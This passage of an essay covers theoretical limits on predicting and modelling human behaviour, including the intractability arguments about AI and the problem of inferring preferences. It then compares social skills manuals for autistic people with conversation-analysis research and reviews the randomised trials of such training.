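*Parameterized Complexity of Theory of Mind Reasoning in Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2018) describes the tractable cognition thesis, a common assumption in cognitive science that people have only abilities they could carry out in a realistic time with limited resources. People understand each other within seconds, so on this assumption an NP-hard model of how they do it must be too general, because it covers situations that people can't handle either. The hardness result therefore rules out an agent that is fast and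 correct in every possible situation, but not one that is fast and correct in most of the situations people are actually in.

### Can anyone learn human behaviour from examples?

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) make the much more ambitious claim that creating a system with human-like cognition by machine learning is intractable. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any learning method, present or future. She can draw as many examples as she likes of situations and what people do in them. She must then find a program of limited size that behaves in roughly human ways.

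They set a very low standard for Dr Ingenia's program. It only has to beat chance by a margin that doesn't shrink too fast as situations become more complex. If a person might show 10 out of 1,000 possible behaviours in some situation, a program that chose at random would pick one of those 10 1% of the time. They argue that even this standard is infeasible to meet, and conclude that any AI systems built in the near future are "at best decoys".

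The proof turns a problem already known to be hard into Dr Ingenia's problem. The hard problem gives strings of 0s and 1s, each labelled 0 or 1. Either a short program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the task is to find out which. Anyone with a fast, all-purpose learning method could train it on the strings and check whether it predicted the labels noticeably better than chance. So if the hard problem has no fast solution, there is no fast, all-purpose learning method.

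In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that Dr Ingenia has to learn only what people do, whereas the proof requires her method to work on any data that a computer could generate efficiently. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure. Someone predicting a chess player's moves, for instance, can ignore every move that the rules forbid. The data in the proof could instead come from a cryptographic function, which is designed to hide any pattern.

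He also shows that the proof, if it worked, would rule out tasks that computers can already do. Its mathematics stays the same if "human behaviour" is replaced by "the labels in ImageNet", a collection of photographs that computers learned to classify years ago, or by the easy task of sorting pictures into light and dark ones. Convolutional networks did well on ImageNet partly because their design suits images. This kind of built-in preference for some patterns over others is called an inductive bias, and a learner with the right one may succeed where a blind search would fail.

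Guerzhoy's objection is convincing, though it doesn't show, and he doesn't claim, that human behaviour is easy to learn. A repaired proof would have to describe human behaviour in precise mathematical terms and show that this behaviour, not just some imaginable data, is hard to learn.

Guerzhoy considers repairing the argument by noting that people can carry out procedures with unpredictable results, such as encrypting a message with a secret one-time pad, a random key used only once. Nobody could learn to predict the encrypted text without the pad. Guerzhoy finds this neither a natural nor an interesting test of learning. Still, it is a small, clear proof that no model can predict everything people do from their past behaviour, though few people would conclude from it that they don't understand their friends.

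### The same behaviour from opposite wishes

An agent might predict everything Anna does without knowing what she wants. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) describe a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each action in each situation a number for how much the person wants it. The planner, which includes the person's reasoning and any biases and mistakes, turns those rewards into a policy, which specifies what the person does in every situation. An observer sees only the policy and has to infer the reward function and the planner from it.

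Suppose Anna always takes tea when someone offers her tea or coffee. At least three descriptions fit.

| Planner | Reward for tea | Reward for coffee | What Anna takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Tea |
| Always picks tea, whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Tea |

In the top row Anna is a rational tea-lover. In the middle row she hates tea but is perfectly anti-rational, so she always picks what she wants least. Offering her juice or charging more for tea would not distinguish these two cases, because reversing both her wishes and the planner leaves her choices unchanged. If p is the planner, R is the reward and −p is the reversed planner, then (−p)(−R) = p(R). In the bottom row she doesn't care what she drinks.

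Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation isn't enough to rule out the anti-rational Anna, whom most people would dismiss as far-fetched. They measure a description's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. The anti-rational description is barely longer than the rational one, since it only adds the two minus signs. The description of someone who wants nothing may well be shorter than a realistic account of a person, which would have to include, for example, how much an irrelevant number changes what she would pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

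They acknowledge that the last step is an argument, not a proof. Comparing lengths also requires a "reasonable" programming language. They liken judging how rational someone is to social skills, which seem simple to people but are very hard to define as an algorithm.

Asking Anna doesn't solve the problem by itself. Her answer, "I like tea", is also behaviour, and an anti-rational Anna who wanted to tell the truth would say the same thing. But people don't seriously wonder whether their friends are anti-rational. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share assumptions about what others are likely to want and how sensibly they pursue it. They call these normative assumptions and argue that nobody could derive them from observation alone. An engineer could build some of them into a machine.

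The result limits interpretation but not prediction, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already predicts the person's behaviour perfectly. This limit matters most to someone acting on another person's behalf. A carer who always gave tea to the Anna in the middle row would predict her choices correctly but make her miserable.

Everyday uncertainty about motives is usually less extreme. A pupil who eats lunch alone may enjoy the quiet, or may want company and not know how to join a group. A teacher can learn something by inviting him to a table and seeing what he does. But if she assumes that anyone who wants company will ask for it, she will misread a pupil who wants it and doesn't ask, and watching him eat alone every day will make her more confident that he prefers it.

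### Beliefs about beliefs

Adam Brandenburger and H. Jerome Keisler found a paradox in game theory, the mathematical study of how people choose when the outcome depends on each other's choices. It can arise when the person being modelled also has a model of the modeller, and it uses a special sense of the word "assume". *From Lawvere to Brandenburger-Keisler* (2010) defines a belief as anything true in all the states of affairs that a person considers possible. An assumption is the person's strongest belief, true in those states and no others. If Ann's only information is that Bob is in the kitchen or the garden, this is her assumption. She also believes that he is at home, but this belief is weaker because it would also be true if he were upstairs.

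*A Non-Self-Referential Paradox in Epistemic Game Theory* (2016) describes a situation in which "Ann believes that Bob assumes that Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong." The paradox arises when we ask whether Ann believes that Bob's assumption is wrong.

1. Suppose she does. Bob assumes, as far as she can tell, that she believes exactly this. She knows her own mind, so she can see that he is right about her. Then she doesn't believe that his assumption is wrong, which contradicts the starting point.
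2. Suppose she doesn't. Then Bob, who assumes that she does, is mistaken about her. She can see this as well, so she believes that his assumption is wrong, which is again a contradiction.

Both answers fail, so nobody can be in the position the sentence describes. *The Sources of Unknowability and Self-refutation in Epistemic and Dynamic Epistemic Logic* (2026) traces this to the same kind of construction as Russell's paradox, which concerns whether the set of all sets that don't contain themselves contains itself.

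Suppose Ann can be in two states of mind. Bob might assume she is in one, in the other, or in either, so he needs three states to cover all his possible assumptions about her. But if Bob has three states, Ann needs seven to cover every assumption she might make about him. Then Bob needs 127, and the numbers keep growing without end. Brandenburger and Keisler proved that the problem remains even if we count only the assumptions that can be stated in the ordinary language of logic. Any such model of two people's beliefs about each other has a hole, meaning something one of them could think about but could not assume.

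This proves that no complete model exists, but the missing parts are very specialised. In conversation, people rarely need to reason much further than "she thinks I'm annoyed with her", and the counting argument gives no reason to expect mistakes at that depth. The theorem also applies to two old friends, but one can still know that the other will be late.

### People who hear the forecast

Someone who learns what another person expects of them can do the opposite. In "An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior" (1965), the philosopher Michael Scriven argued that this makes some people unpredictable in principle. If a friend tells Anna that she will choose tea, and she is determined to prove him wrong, she will choose coffee. Keeping the prediction secret would not stop the person Scriven imagined, who has the same information and powers of calculation as the predictor, and so can work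 out the prediction and defy it.

David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that Scriven had assumed, without justification, that both people would have time to finish their calculations. To predict Anna, the friend must work through her calculation, which includes her attempt to work through his. The longer either of them calculates, the longer the other needs, so there may be no amount of time in which both can finish. If Anna can't finish, she can't be sure of defying him. If the friend can't finish, he fails for lack of time, which doesn't show that her choice was unpredictable in principle.

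Donald MacKay, a physicist who studied the brain, argued in "On the Logical Indeterminacy of a Free Choice" (1960) that there is no complete description of a person's brain that she would be wrong to reject. Suppose a scientist could write down the exact state of Anna's brain and what she is about to do. If she read the description and believed it, her brain would change, and the description would no longer be accurate. The scientist could revise it so that it would become true once she believed it, but then it would be false if she didn't. MacKay allowed that an observer who didn't interfere with her might still predict her correctly, so his argument limits what a predictor can tell her more than what the predictor can know.

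In 1954 the economist Herbert Simon, and separately Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, showed that a public forecast can come true even when people react to it, provided the forecaster allows for the reaction in advance. Suppose 80% of the pupils at a school would eat in the canteen if nobody made a forecast, but many dislike crowds. For every 10 percentage points in a published forecast, another 5% of all pupils eat elsewhere. If the forecast is x, the share who come is therefore 0.8 − 0.5x.

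Publishing 80% would be a mistake, because only 40% would then come. If the school published 40% the next day, 60% would come. The forecast is correct only if the number published equals the number who turn up:

x = 0.8 − 0.5x

1.5x = 0.8

x ≈ 0.53

If the school announces 53%, about 53% of the pupils come. Mathematicians call such a value a fixed point. One always exists if turnout changes with the forecast without sudden jumps. On a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the turnout up the side, an unbroken line from the left edge to the right has to meet the diagonal, where the two are equal.

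Anna's choice between tea and coffee does involve a jump. If she always does the opposite of what she hears, neither forecast can come true, so there is no fixed point. A forecast announced to a crowd of mildly contrary people can often still come true, but the forecaster also has to know how they will react, and in real life that may be the hardest thing to find out.

Stated social norms are often predictions that become more reliable when people hear them. For example, people who hear "People here keep to the left on the stairs" are more likely to keep left, because they don't want to bump into anyone. A child who learns such a rule can better predict what others will do and also becomes easier for them to predict.

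### Small differences that grow

Pierre-Simon Laplace wrote in 1814 that an intelligence which knew every force in nature and the position of everything in it could calculate the whole future. But in a chaotic system, small errors in that knowledge grow exponentially. If the error in a measurement starts at one part in a thousand and doubles every day, after ten days it is as large as the thing being measured. An instrument a thousand times as precise would extend the forecast by only another ten days. No instrument is perfectly precise, and quantum physics seems to rule one out, so even an unlimited intellect would soon lose track of such a system.

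Weather forecasts, for example, are quite good for a few days, but after about ten they become less accurate than quoting the average weather for that place and time of year. The averages are still useful. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Oslo on a given day next January, but it will probably be cold. In some chaotic systems, however, the averages also shift unpredictably.

It is unclear how much of this applies to people. Single neurons and small groups of them sometimes behave chaotically, but it is not known whether the brain as a whole magnifies tiny disturbances into different decisions. If it does, nobody will ever predict exactly what Anna will be thinking next Tuesday afternoon, though few people would have expected that to be possible. Much everyday behaviour must still be fairly insensitive to such disturbances. Anna could not keep a regular distance from her classmates if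 a slight change in one neuron decided whether she stepped back.

People can also manage a system that they can't predict far ahead. A pinball table is chaotic, and a good player copes by keeping the ball where the flippers can reach it. Conversation can be managed in a similar way, since a speaker who sees a puzzled face can rephrase. With each correction, the speaker also updates their estimate of what the other person is thinking, so errors have less time to grow.

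Landgrebe and Smith argue against human-level AI from a related view of people as complex systems. In *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), they conclude that the models a machine would need in open-ended, "non-ergodic" environments "are not and will not become achievable". A process is ergodic if watching it for long enough shows how it behaves in general, as with repeated throws of a die. A friendship isn't ergodic, because one quarrel can change what follows, and earlier months may be a poor guide to later ones.

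Landgrebe and Smith also answer two kinds of critic. Some cite theorems that a large enough neural network can approximate a very wide range of functions, and the principle that a universal computer could simulate any physical process. Others point to rising scores on AI tests, which Landgrebe and Smith say are unreliable, partly because test questions have leaked into the training data. A fair objection to the first group is that a network which exists in theory may be impossible to find by training. But answering critics does not prove the original claim, and an agent may not need to reproduce a complex system to deal with it. Friends live in the same non-ergodic world without a mathematical model of each other's brains, and they still notice a quarrel and change what they expect.

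### No complete model and no accurate model

A single wrong case makes a model incomplete, but an incomplete model can still be good enough for a particular purpose. For example, a model that was wrong about only one conversation in ten thousand would be more accurate about people than any person is.

As with the exceptions to "Do not interrupt", what matters is how often the difficult cases come up. A proof about worst cases can establish that some combinations of goals would take longer than the age of the universe to sort out, but only observation can show how often such combinations arise in everyday life. Their frequency may also differ between tasks. Hidden preferences matter far more when choosing a present for Anna than when estimating how many pupils will use the canteen.

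These limits apply to people as well as machines, except for Landgrebe and Smith's claim, which is only about machines. If these limits ruled out accurate models, they would rule out the ones people already use to meet friends, take turns and avoid giving offence. A critic could still argue that people have an advantage no machine can ever have, such as a body or a life among other people, but that further claim would need its own evidence.

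## What social skills manuals teach, compared with recorded conversation

Formal limits on what any agent can know explain little about the rules that teachers write for autistic people. Those rules may fail for the much simpler reason that they describe conversation inaccurately. Researchers can check this by comparing the rules with recordings of people talking.

### How the manuals turn norms into instructions

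Carol Gray, then a teacher in Michigan, began writing Social Stories in the early 1990s. In her guidelines, she asks for at least two sentences about the situation, or about what people in it think and feel, for every sentence that suggests what to do. The story about standing too close, for example, describes the classmates' feelings as well as suggesting a distance of three feet. Because each story is for one child and one situation, it can leave out most exceptions. A story about standing too close in the classroom doesn't need to explain that people stand closer together in lifts. But the child will need another story when a different problem comes up.

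Lists of the "hidden curriculum" cover far more situations in much less detail. The term comes from research on schools, where it means what pupils have to learn that is not on the timetable. Brenda Smith Myles and colleagues published a book of such lists in 2004. Typical entries are that interrupting is impolite except in an emergency, and that one teacher may allow chewing gum while another punishes it. The advice about gum is reliable because it leaves pupils to find out what each teacher allows.

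Michelle Garcia Winner, a speech and language therapist, designed Social Thinking to teach the reasoning behind social behaviour as well as the behaviour itself. Children practise working out what other people know and feel. They also learn to keep mental "files" on what each person likes, so they have something to talk about next time.

PEERS, a course that Elizabeth Laugeson and Fred Frankel developed at the University of California, Los Angeles, breaks social norms into steps. A teenager who wants to join a conversation learns to watch and listen first, check that he can follow it and has something to add, and then avoid talking for too long. Teenagers rehearse the steps in role plays while their parents, in a separate group, learn to coach them. Warner and Laugeson (2025), in *Socialization and Social Skills Programs for Autistic People Across the Lifespan*, list other topics such as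 humour, sportsmanship, get-togethers and bullying. They report that people use PEERS in more than 150 countries, and that teams from Iceland to Pakistan have adapted it because some social skills depend on cultural norms.

*A Review of Social Skills Manuals for Adolescents with Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Hall, Leinert and Jacquez, 2018) covers 25 manuals, found through Google and Amazon, that teach several social skills to autistic teenagers. All 25 covered conversation, which the reviewers defined as skills such as answering questions and staying on topic. Twenty-three focused on nonverbal behaviour, such as body language and eye contact. Twenty-two included taking turns and seeing other people's point of view, and 19 included friendship or dating. Ten manuals fixed the order of the lessons, while nine encouraged group leaders to choose content for each learner. The number of lessons ranged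 from 12 to 70, and one book consisted mainly of 195 worksheets. Some manuals also covered matters with fairly plain rules, such as hygiene and behaviour in the school cafeteria.

### A question that sounded like a taunt

*Commentary on Social Skills Training Curricula for Individuals with ASD* (Bottema-Beutel, Park and Kim, 2017) compares parts of PEERS and Social Thinking with findings from conversation analysis. Conversation analysts study recordings of everyday talk turn by turn to find out how the speakers themselves organise it. Their main evidence for how someone understood a remark is what that person did next.

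In the PEERS manual's section "Rules for Trading Information", Laugeson and Frankel write that "The most important goal of trading information is to find common interests". Winner similarly describes language as a way of giving others access to our thoughts, experiences and feelings. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues call this a fundamental misconception. People talk to do things, such as invite, agree, tease or complain, and passing on information is often secondary.

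The main example is a recorded exchange between a mother and her adolescent son, Rus, about a meeting she plans to attend. Rus says he knows where she is going. She asks where, he mentions the eighth grade, and she confirms it. Then she asks, "Do you know who's going to that meeting?" Rus replies, "Who." She says she doesn't know. After a fifth of a second, he says "Oh" and names two women who will probably be there, along with some of the teachers.

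Rus could have named these people straight away, but he said "Who". Bottema-Beutel and colleagues interpret his opening remark as a taunt, and suggest that he heard his mother's question as a taunt in return and assumed she already knew the answer. He says "Oh" when he realises that she doesn't, and that she was really asking. Emanuel Schegloff, one of the founders of conversation analysis, discussed the same exchange in 1988, but thought Rus took the question as the lead-in to some news, as when someone asks "Do you know what happened today?" and waits to hear "What?" On either interpretation, Rus didn't at first hear a request for information.

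The example is weaker evidence against the manuals than it seems, because Rus's mother did want information. A learner who treated every question as a request for information would have understood her sooner than Rus did. The same learner would misunderstand many other questions, though. A parent who asks a teenager at midnight, "Do you know what time it is?" is usually complaining. The misunderstanding also caused Rus and his mother very little trouble, because she only had to say that she didn't know and he corrected himself.

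### Topics, openings and "How are you?"

Both courses also teach that people need to settle on a topic to get a conversation going. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues answer that the topic of a recorded conversation is often hard to identify. The talk holds together because one action leads people to expect another. A greeting calls for a greeting, an invitation for an answer, and someone who says the soup is good will probably hear what the others think of it. Even a remark that names a topic may have a purpose other than introducing it. "We were just talking about you!" tells a newcomer that they are welcome to join in.

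PEERS advises learners to find out which topics the other person dislikes and avoid them. But close friends spend a lot of time talking about things they dislike, such as a bad boss or a painful knee, and complaining together can bring them closer. The advice is also hard to follow, because a learner usually has to raise a topic to find out that it is unwelcome.

The courses' advice on starting a conversation has a similar weakness, since it is mostly about adding the right amount of relevant information. Harvey Sacks, another founder of conversation analysis, observed that people who don't know each other well need a reason to start talking, which he called a "ticket". One kind of ticket is trouble the other person should know about, such as a dropped glove or, in Sacks's example, burning trousers. The speaker doesn't need to know the other person's interests. At a bus stop, "You waiting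 for the bus?" can start a conversation even though the answer is obvious, because it treats both people as being in the same position.

Much small talk carries hardly any information. "How are you?" may be only a greeting or a real question, and the people talking settle which it is as they go. The man whom Garfinkel's student asked to explain his "How are you?" had clearly meant it as a greeting. A friend who asks the same thing in a hospital corridor and then waits probably wants to know. Winner presents small talk as a way of gathering information to find a topic that interests both people. A learner who took this literally might start a long conversation with every colleague who says "How are you?" in passing.

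### Norms people bring and norms they work out

Bottema-Beutel and colleagues accept that conversation has norms. They distinguish "top-down" expectations, which people bring with them, from "bottom-up" processes, in which people negotiate norms while they talk. In a classroom, pupils know before the lesson starts that they should stay seated and keep quiet while the teacher gives instructions. Two friends, by contrast, may develop jokes and ways of talking that would be rude or meaningless to anyone else.

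Most encounters involve both. In one example, a doctor uses technical language with a nurse and then asks a child, "Do you have a monkey in your ear?" The question is funny because doctors don't normally talk that way. In another, a professor writes a reference that mentions only a student's punctuality. People expect a reference to be informative, so the reader concludes that there wasn't much else to praise.

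In both cases, the hearer has to know the norm to understand a speaker who breaks it. A manual could state what people normally expect of a doctor or a reference, but the learner would also have to recognise that the speaker broke the norm on purpose, and work out why. A list of norms is therefore more useful as part of a model of people than as the whole model.

The authors accept that teachers can state some norms directly, such as how to contribute to a class discussion and how to set personal boundaries and respect other people's, which matters especially in romantic relationships. They object to using the same method to teach people how to become close.

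### Better descriptions

Comparison with recordings gives good grounds for calling the two courses' account of conversation inaccurate. It can't show that nobody could write a better one, and conversation analysts have in fact written better ones. In 1974, Sacks, Schegloff and Gail Jefferson published a short set of rules for who speaks next, which apply whenever the current speaker could be finished:

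1. If the speaker has chosen someone, for instance by asking them a question, that person should speak.
2. If not, whoever starts first gets the turn.
3. If nobody starts, the speaker may continue.

These rules explain much more than "Do not interrupt" does, including why a learner who waits for two seconds of silence will rarely get a turn. Someone else will have started first, often without any gap, because listeners can tell from grammar and intonation that a sentence is about to end. The learner still has to recognise when a speaker could be finished, so Wittgenstein's regress still applies. But the rules are explicit, and they came from studying what people do.

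Bottema-Beutel and colleagues also discuss only two programmes, and they chose a few excerpts to illustrate the programmes' assumptions. They didn't count how often each rule would have been bad advice in a large collection of recordings, so the rule about finding common interests may fail in only some conversations between teenagers. Two pupils who have just met may well look for common interests, and the PEERS advice on trading information was meant for that situation.

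Bottema-Beutel and colleagues do think people can learn about interaction from teaching. They recommend adapting a method that Elizabeth Stokoe devised to train police officers. She had found that role plays proceed quite differently from real encounters, so her trainees watch recordings of real ones. They look for moments that the speakers treated as trouble and discuss what might have helped. Autistic learners could study talk from situations they face, and then practise with other people. Bottema-Beutel and colleagues also want learners to discuss where norms come from, whom they put at a disadvantage, and what might happen if someone chose not to follow them. They say researchers would still have to test all this in trials.

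### In defence of simple rules

Defenders of the manuals can reply that the rules are simple on purpose. Autistic learners often say they prefer explicit instruction, and a full account of how people open a conversation would be too long to remember. Warner and Laugeson call the skills in PEERS "ecologically valid", meaning that learners can use them in real life. A rule can be useful in this way even if it doesn't describe conversation correctly.

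A bolder defence would be that the rules describe what well-liked teenagers do. Recordings of such teenagers would then be the right way to check them, and the findings on topics and openings suggest that at least some of the rules would match the recordings poorly.

Like phrasebooks, social rules probably work best when the other person's replies are fairly predictable. *Fit-for-purpose Psychological Interventions to Support the Well-Being of Autistic Adults* describes programmes that teach adults to make telephone calls or ask for help. Some also explain the dominant social norms so that participants feel less anxious about social situations. These explanations can reduce anxiety even if participants never follow the norms.

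The same review notes that training is contentious when it assumes there is one correct way to interact and that autistic people should adopt it. Warner and Laugeson partly agree. They want teachers to present the strategies as a choice, and they think it is unethical to force anyone to learn them. Simple rules may still not be worth learning if following them is exhausting, as some autistic people report, or if they don't change everyday behaviour, which controlled trials can test.

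### What conversation partners mind

Even an accurate rule is of little use if it corrects something that nobody minds. For *Partner Perceptions of Conversations with Individuals with Autism Spectrum Disorder*, Sng, Carter and colleagues (2020) surveyed 258 people online about what they find difficult when talking with autistic people. Each respondent thought of one autistic person who could speak in sentences, then rated 29 kinds of behaviour from 1 to 3 for how often each happened and how much of a problem it was. Nearly half of the respondents were parents, and 67 were autistic themselves.

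| Behaviour | Average frequency | Average problem rating |
|---|---|---|
| Starts a conversation abruptly, without small talk | 2.58 | About 1.4 |
| Assumes the listener knows the background | 2.37 | 1.84 |
| Can't explain why they feel as they do | 2.26 | 1.90 |
| Has difficulty telling what happened | 2.16 | 1.78 |
| Can't say how they feel | About 2.1 | 1.86 |

No behaviour had an average rating as high as 2 ("somewhat of a problem"). Abrupt openings were the most common behaviour but among those that bothered people least. Lack of eye contact was also common and caused little trouble. The respondents had more difficulty when the other person couldn't talk about feelings or left out what a listener needed to know.

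Autistic respondents reported most of the 29 behaviours about as often as non-autistic respondents did, but rated 28 of them as less of a problem. Their average problem rating was 1.36, compared with 1.60 among non-autistic respondents, a moderate difference. The only behaviour they rated as more of a problem, and only very slightly, was standing too close or too far away. Teaching a child to stand three feet from classmates may therefore benefit autistic classmates too, though neither group considered distance much of a problem.

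Sng and colleagues compared these ratings with what researchers study and didn't examine any manuals, but the results don't fit well with what the manuals teach. Nearly all the manuals that Hall and colleagues reviewed cover nonverbal behaviour, and both PEERS and Social Thinking give a lot of attention to starting or joining conversations. But a mother hardly expects her son to make small talk before asking where his shoes are, while a group of teenagers may be much less forgiving when he walks up and starts talking. The respondents also knew the person's diagnosis, and many were close to the person, which probably made them more tolerant than strangers would be. The survey is therefore better evidence about family and friends than about the new acquaintances that many courses prepare people to meet.

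The behaviour with the highest problem rating, being unable to explain a feeling, was missing from the first version of the survey, which Sng and colleagues based on published research. They added it after trying the survey out on a clinical psychologist and five special educators. More rules about conversation may not help with this difficulty. Some researchers think autistic people can have difficulty identifying their own emotions, and someone who doesn't know why he is upset can't tell a friend, even if he knows that friends like to be told.

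## Controlled trials of teaching social rules

Researchers use randomised controlled trials to test whether courses in social rules help the people who take them. They recruit autistic children or teenagers, randomly assign some of them to take the course, and compare the two groups afterwards. They need the comparison because children also change without teaching. A shy twelve-year-old, for example, may talk more at thirteen without having taken a course.

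In most trials, the comparison group goes on a waiting list and takes the course later. Such a trial can show that attending is better than waiting, but not whether the teaching itself helps, because children who attend also get months of company, attentive adults and hopeful parents, any of which might help. A better comparison is an active control group, which meets just as often to do something else.

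### Who does the rating

The measured effect of social skills training depends heavily on who judges whether a child has improved. Parents see their child every day, but they usually know whether he took the course. Wolstencroft, Robinson and colleagues (2018), in *A Systematic Review of Group Social Skills Interventions, and Meta-analysis of Outcomes*, describe how each kind of informant can misjudge improvement. Parents and participants tend to report the improvement they expect. Teachers are less prone to this, but they see only part of a pupil's social life and may miss a real change. Observers who don't know who took the course are probably the hardest to mislead, though they often see only a few minutes of behaviour in one place.

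Parents can see an improvement in their child because they expect one, and can miss a difference that shows up among the child's peers. Kang, Rosen and colleagues (2025), in *A single-blind active-control randomized controlled trial of group-based social competence intervention*, assigned 55 autistic young people to either a drama-based course or a closely matched control group, without telling parents which. Parents in the two groups reported similar social skills afterwards, but their ratings of improvement were related to which group they believed their child was in. Other young people's ratings did favour the drama course, whose participants gained more in how quickly peers liked them and in mutual friendships. This was still true ten weeks later.

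### Results across trials

Reviewers combine trials that used different questionnaires by converting each result to an effect size, g. This is the difference between the average scores of the treated and untreated groups, divided by the standard deviation, which measures how spread out the scores are. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

Gates, Kang and Lerner (2017), in *Efficacy of group social skills interventions for youth with autism spectrum disorder*, pooled 19 randomised trials up to January 2016, with participants up to the age of 21. The overall effect was 0.51. If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant who took a course did better than about 70% of those who didn't. The effect varied a great deal with the source of the rating.

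| Source | Effect size (g) | Untreated participants scoring below the average treated one |
|---|---|---|
| Participants themselves | 0.92 | 82% |
| Tasks | 0.58 | 72% |
| Parents | 0.47 | 68% |
| Observers | 0.40 | 66% |
| Teachers | Not significant | |

The effect was largest in the participants' own reports, but it came entirely from what they said they had learned. The effect was 1.15 for knowledge of skilled social behaviour and 0.28 for behaving that way. The second figure was not statistically significant, so the courses may have changed behaviour a little or not at all.

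*Improving Social Knowledge and Skills among Adolescents with Autism* (Zheng, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reviewed 12 studies of the PEERS course and pooled nine of them. The effects were moderate to large, with knowledge improving most and the number of get-togethers improving least. But the course's developers wrote the knowledge test, and a large gain is fairly easy to produce when a test covers the lessons, because a teenager can do well by remembering what the group leader said. Nearly all the other ratings came from parents or participants who knew who had taken the course.

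Wolstencroft and colleagues' own results were also more favourable than those of Gates and colleagues. Looking only at parents' ratings in trials with waiting lists, they found an effect of 0.85 on a questionnaire about autistic traits and 0.56 on one about social skills. These numbers are open to some doubt because parents also reported an improvement of 0.90 in repetitive behaviour and narrow interests, about as much as in social communication, although none of the teaching materials dealt with either. Wolstencroft and colleagues suggest that the children became less anxious, or learned to hide behaviour that others disapprove of. Hopeful parents may also have given better ratings for everything.

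Several other reviews also find medium effects. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about interventions for autism spectrum disorders?* summarises a review of five trials with 196 participants, in which groups improved overall social competence with an effect of 0.47. Only one trial in that review tested understanding of idioms, and it found almost no effect (0.05). *Effectiveness of Social Skills Interventions in young people aged 12 to 25*, a preprint covering 15 studies and 1,244 people, reports an effect of 0.49 on observed social skills, so the gains are not confined to parents' questionnaires. *Effectiveness of Social Skills Training Interventions for Children With Autism Spectrum Disorder* (Alahmari and Alhabbad, 2025) could pool only four studies and found a small to moderate effect that was not significant.

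*A Systematic Review of Implicit Versus Explicit Social Skills Group Programs* (Afsharnejad, Whitehorne-Smith and colleagues, 2024), the largest and least encouraging of these reviews, covers 65 randomised trials from 2013 to 2023 and pools the results of 49. It reports a high possibility of publication bias, which arises when trials with disappointing results stay unpublished. Suppose twenty teams test a useless course on thirty children each. A few will get good results by luck, and if only those teams publish, the course will look effective. Reviewers check whether small trials report large benefits and hardly any report small or negative effects, then estimate how the missing trials would have changed the average.

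After this correction, Afsharnejad and colleagues found no overall effect, though small effects remained when they analysed ratings by participants, parents and researchers separately. The correction is an estimate, and small trials sometimes find larger effects for reasons other than publication bias, such as closer supervision. Wolstencroft and colleagues had found no substantial publication bias, but with only eight trials they could easily have missed it. The average course probably teaches participants a good deal about what it recommends but changes their everyday behaviour only slightly, if at all.

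### Teaching with and without stated rules

Afsharnejad and colleagues also compared explicit programmes with implicit ones and found no significant difference. Explicit programmes state a skill and then have children practise it. In implicit programmes, children are supposed to pick up the skills through shared activities, such as putting on a play. If the main trouble with courses were that nobody can put social norms into words, implicit programmes should do better, because they don't depend on the wording.

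Programmes that barely try to state the norms seem to have much the same difficulty as those that teach them explicitly, so at least part of the shortfall must have another cause. This weakens the argument that the courses disappoint because nobody can state the norms. But the comparison is rough, because it sets some trials against others, which may also have differed in the children they recruited and the questionnaires they used. And if neither kind of programme has much effect, any difference between them would be small.

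The results also don't rule out that people can learn norms from examples. A weekly programme might offer twenty hours of shared activity, while a child who learns norms without lessons has years of it. A child or computer program that needs thousands of examples would appear to have failed after twenty hours.

### A Dutch trial with filmed conversations

Idris, van Pelt and colleagues (2022) dealt with several of these problems at once in a Dutch trial of PEERS, *A randomized controlled trial to examine the effectiveness of the Dutch version*. They assigned 106 autistic teenagers to PEERS or to an active control course called ROAD. Both courses had fourteen weekly 90-minute sessions, with homework. ROAD covered subjects such as self-acceptance, planning, anger and sexuality, and gave no training in conversation. PEERS also had fourteen sessions for parents, while parents in the ROAD group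 received summaries by email.

The team had already adapted PEERS to the Netherlands. The most striking change was that the Dutch version teaches learners to seem unimpressed by gossip, whereas the American version teaches them to respond with amazement. People who knew both the course and the country could evidently see that a stated rule didn't fit and replace it.

The main test was a three-minute conversation with a non-autistic stranger of the same age and the opposite sex. The teenager had to start the conversation, and the stranger had instructions to be warm and interested. Coders watched films of these conversations and rated seven qualities, such as expressiveness and rapport, from 1 to 7, without knowing which course the teenager had taken or whether the film came from before or after it. The total score excluded the number of questions the teenager asked, partly because PEERS teaches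 "don't be an interviewer", so more questions could mean either better or worse behaviour.

| Average score | PEERS: before | After | 14 weeks later | ROAD: before | After | 14 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filmed conversation (higher is better) | 30.1 | 30.2 | 33.6 | 28.9 | 30.5 | 29.6 |
| Teenagers' own ratings of their skills (higher is better) | 82.3 | 90.8 | 94.5 | 85.0 | 88.9 | 88.1 |
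| Parents' ratings of difficulties (lower is better) | 88.9 | 69.1 | 62.3 | 86.2 | 72.8 | 70.0 |
| Teachers' ratings of difficulties (lower is better) | 77.9 | 72.6 | 65.1 | 73.9 | 63.3 | 65.1 |

PEERS had a significant advantage in the teenagers' own ratings and the parents' ratings of difficulties. The two courses did not differ significantly on the filmed conversations or the teachers' ratings. Teachers were not supposed to know which course a pupil was taking, but PEERS parents had spent fourteen sessions learning to coach the skills they were later asked about.

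Both groups improved at some of what PEERS teaches. Before the courses, 60% of the PEERS group and 67% of the ROAD group took the initiative to end the filmed conversation. Afterwards, 95% and 94% did. Idris and colleagues think ROAD may have made its participants more confident, which would make it easier to start and finish a conversation. By the second test, the teenagers had also done it once before and knew that somebody would knock on the door after three minutes.

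But the trial was too small to rule out a useful benefit. The researchers had calculated that they needed 128 teenagers to detect a medium effect, and only 54 did the filmed conversation at the last follow-up. By then the PEERS group was ahead by four points, roughly half a standard deviation. The difference may be due to chance, or it may be a benefit that takes months of practice to appear.

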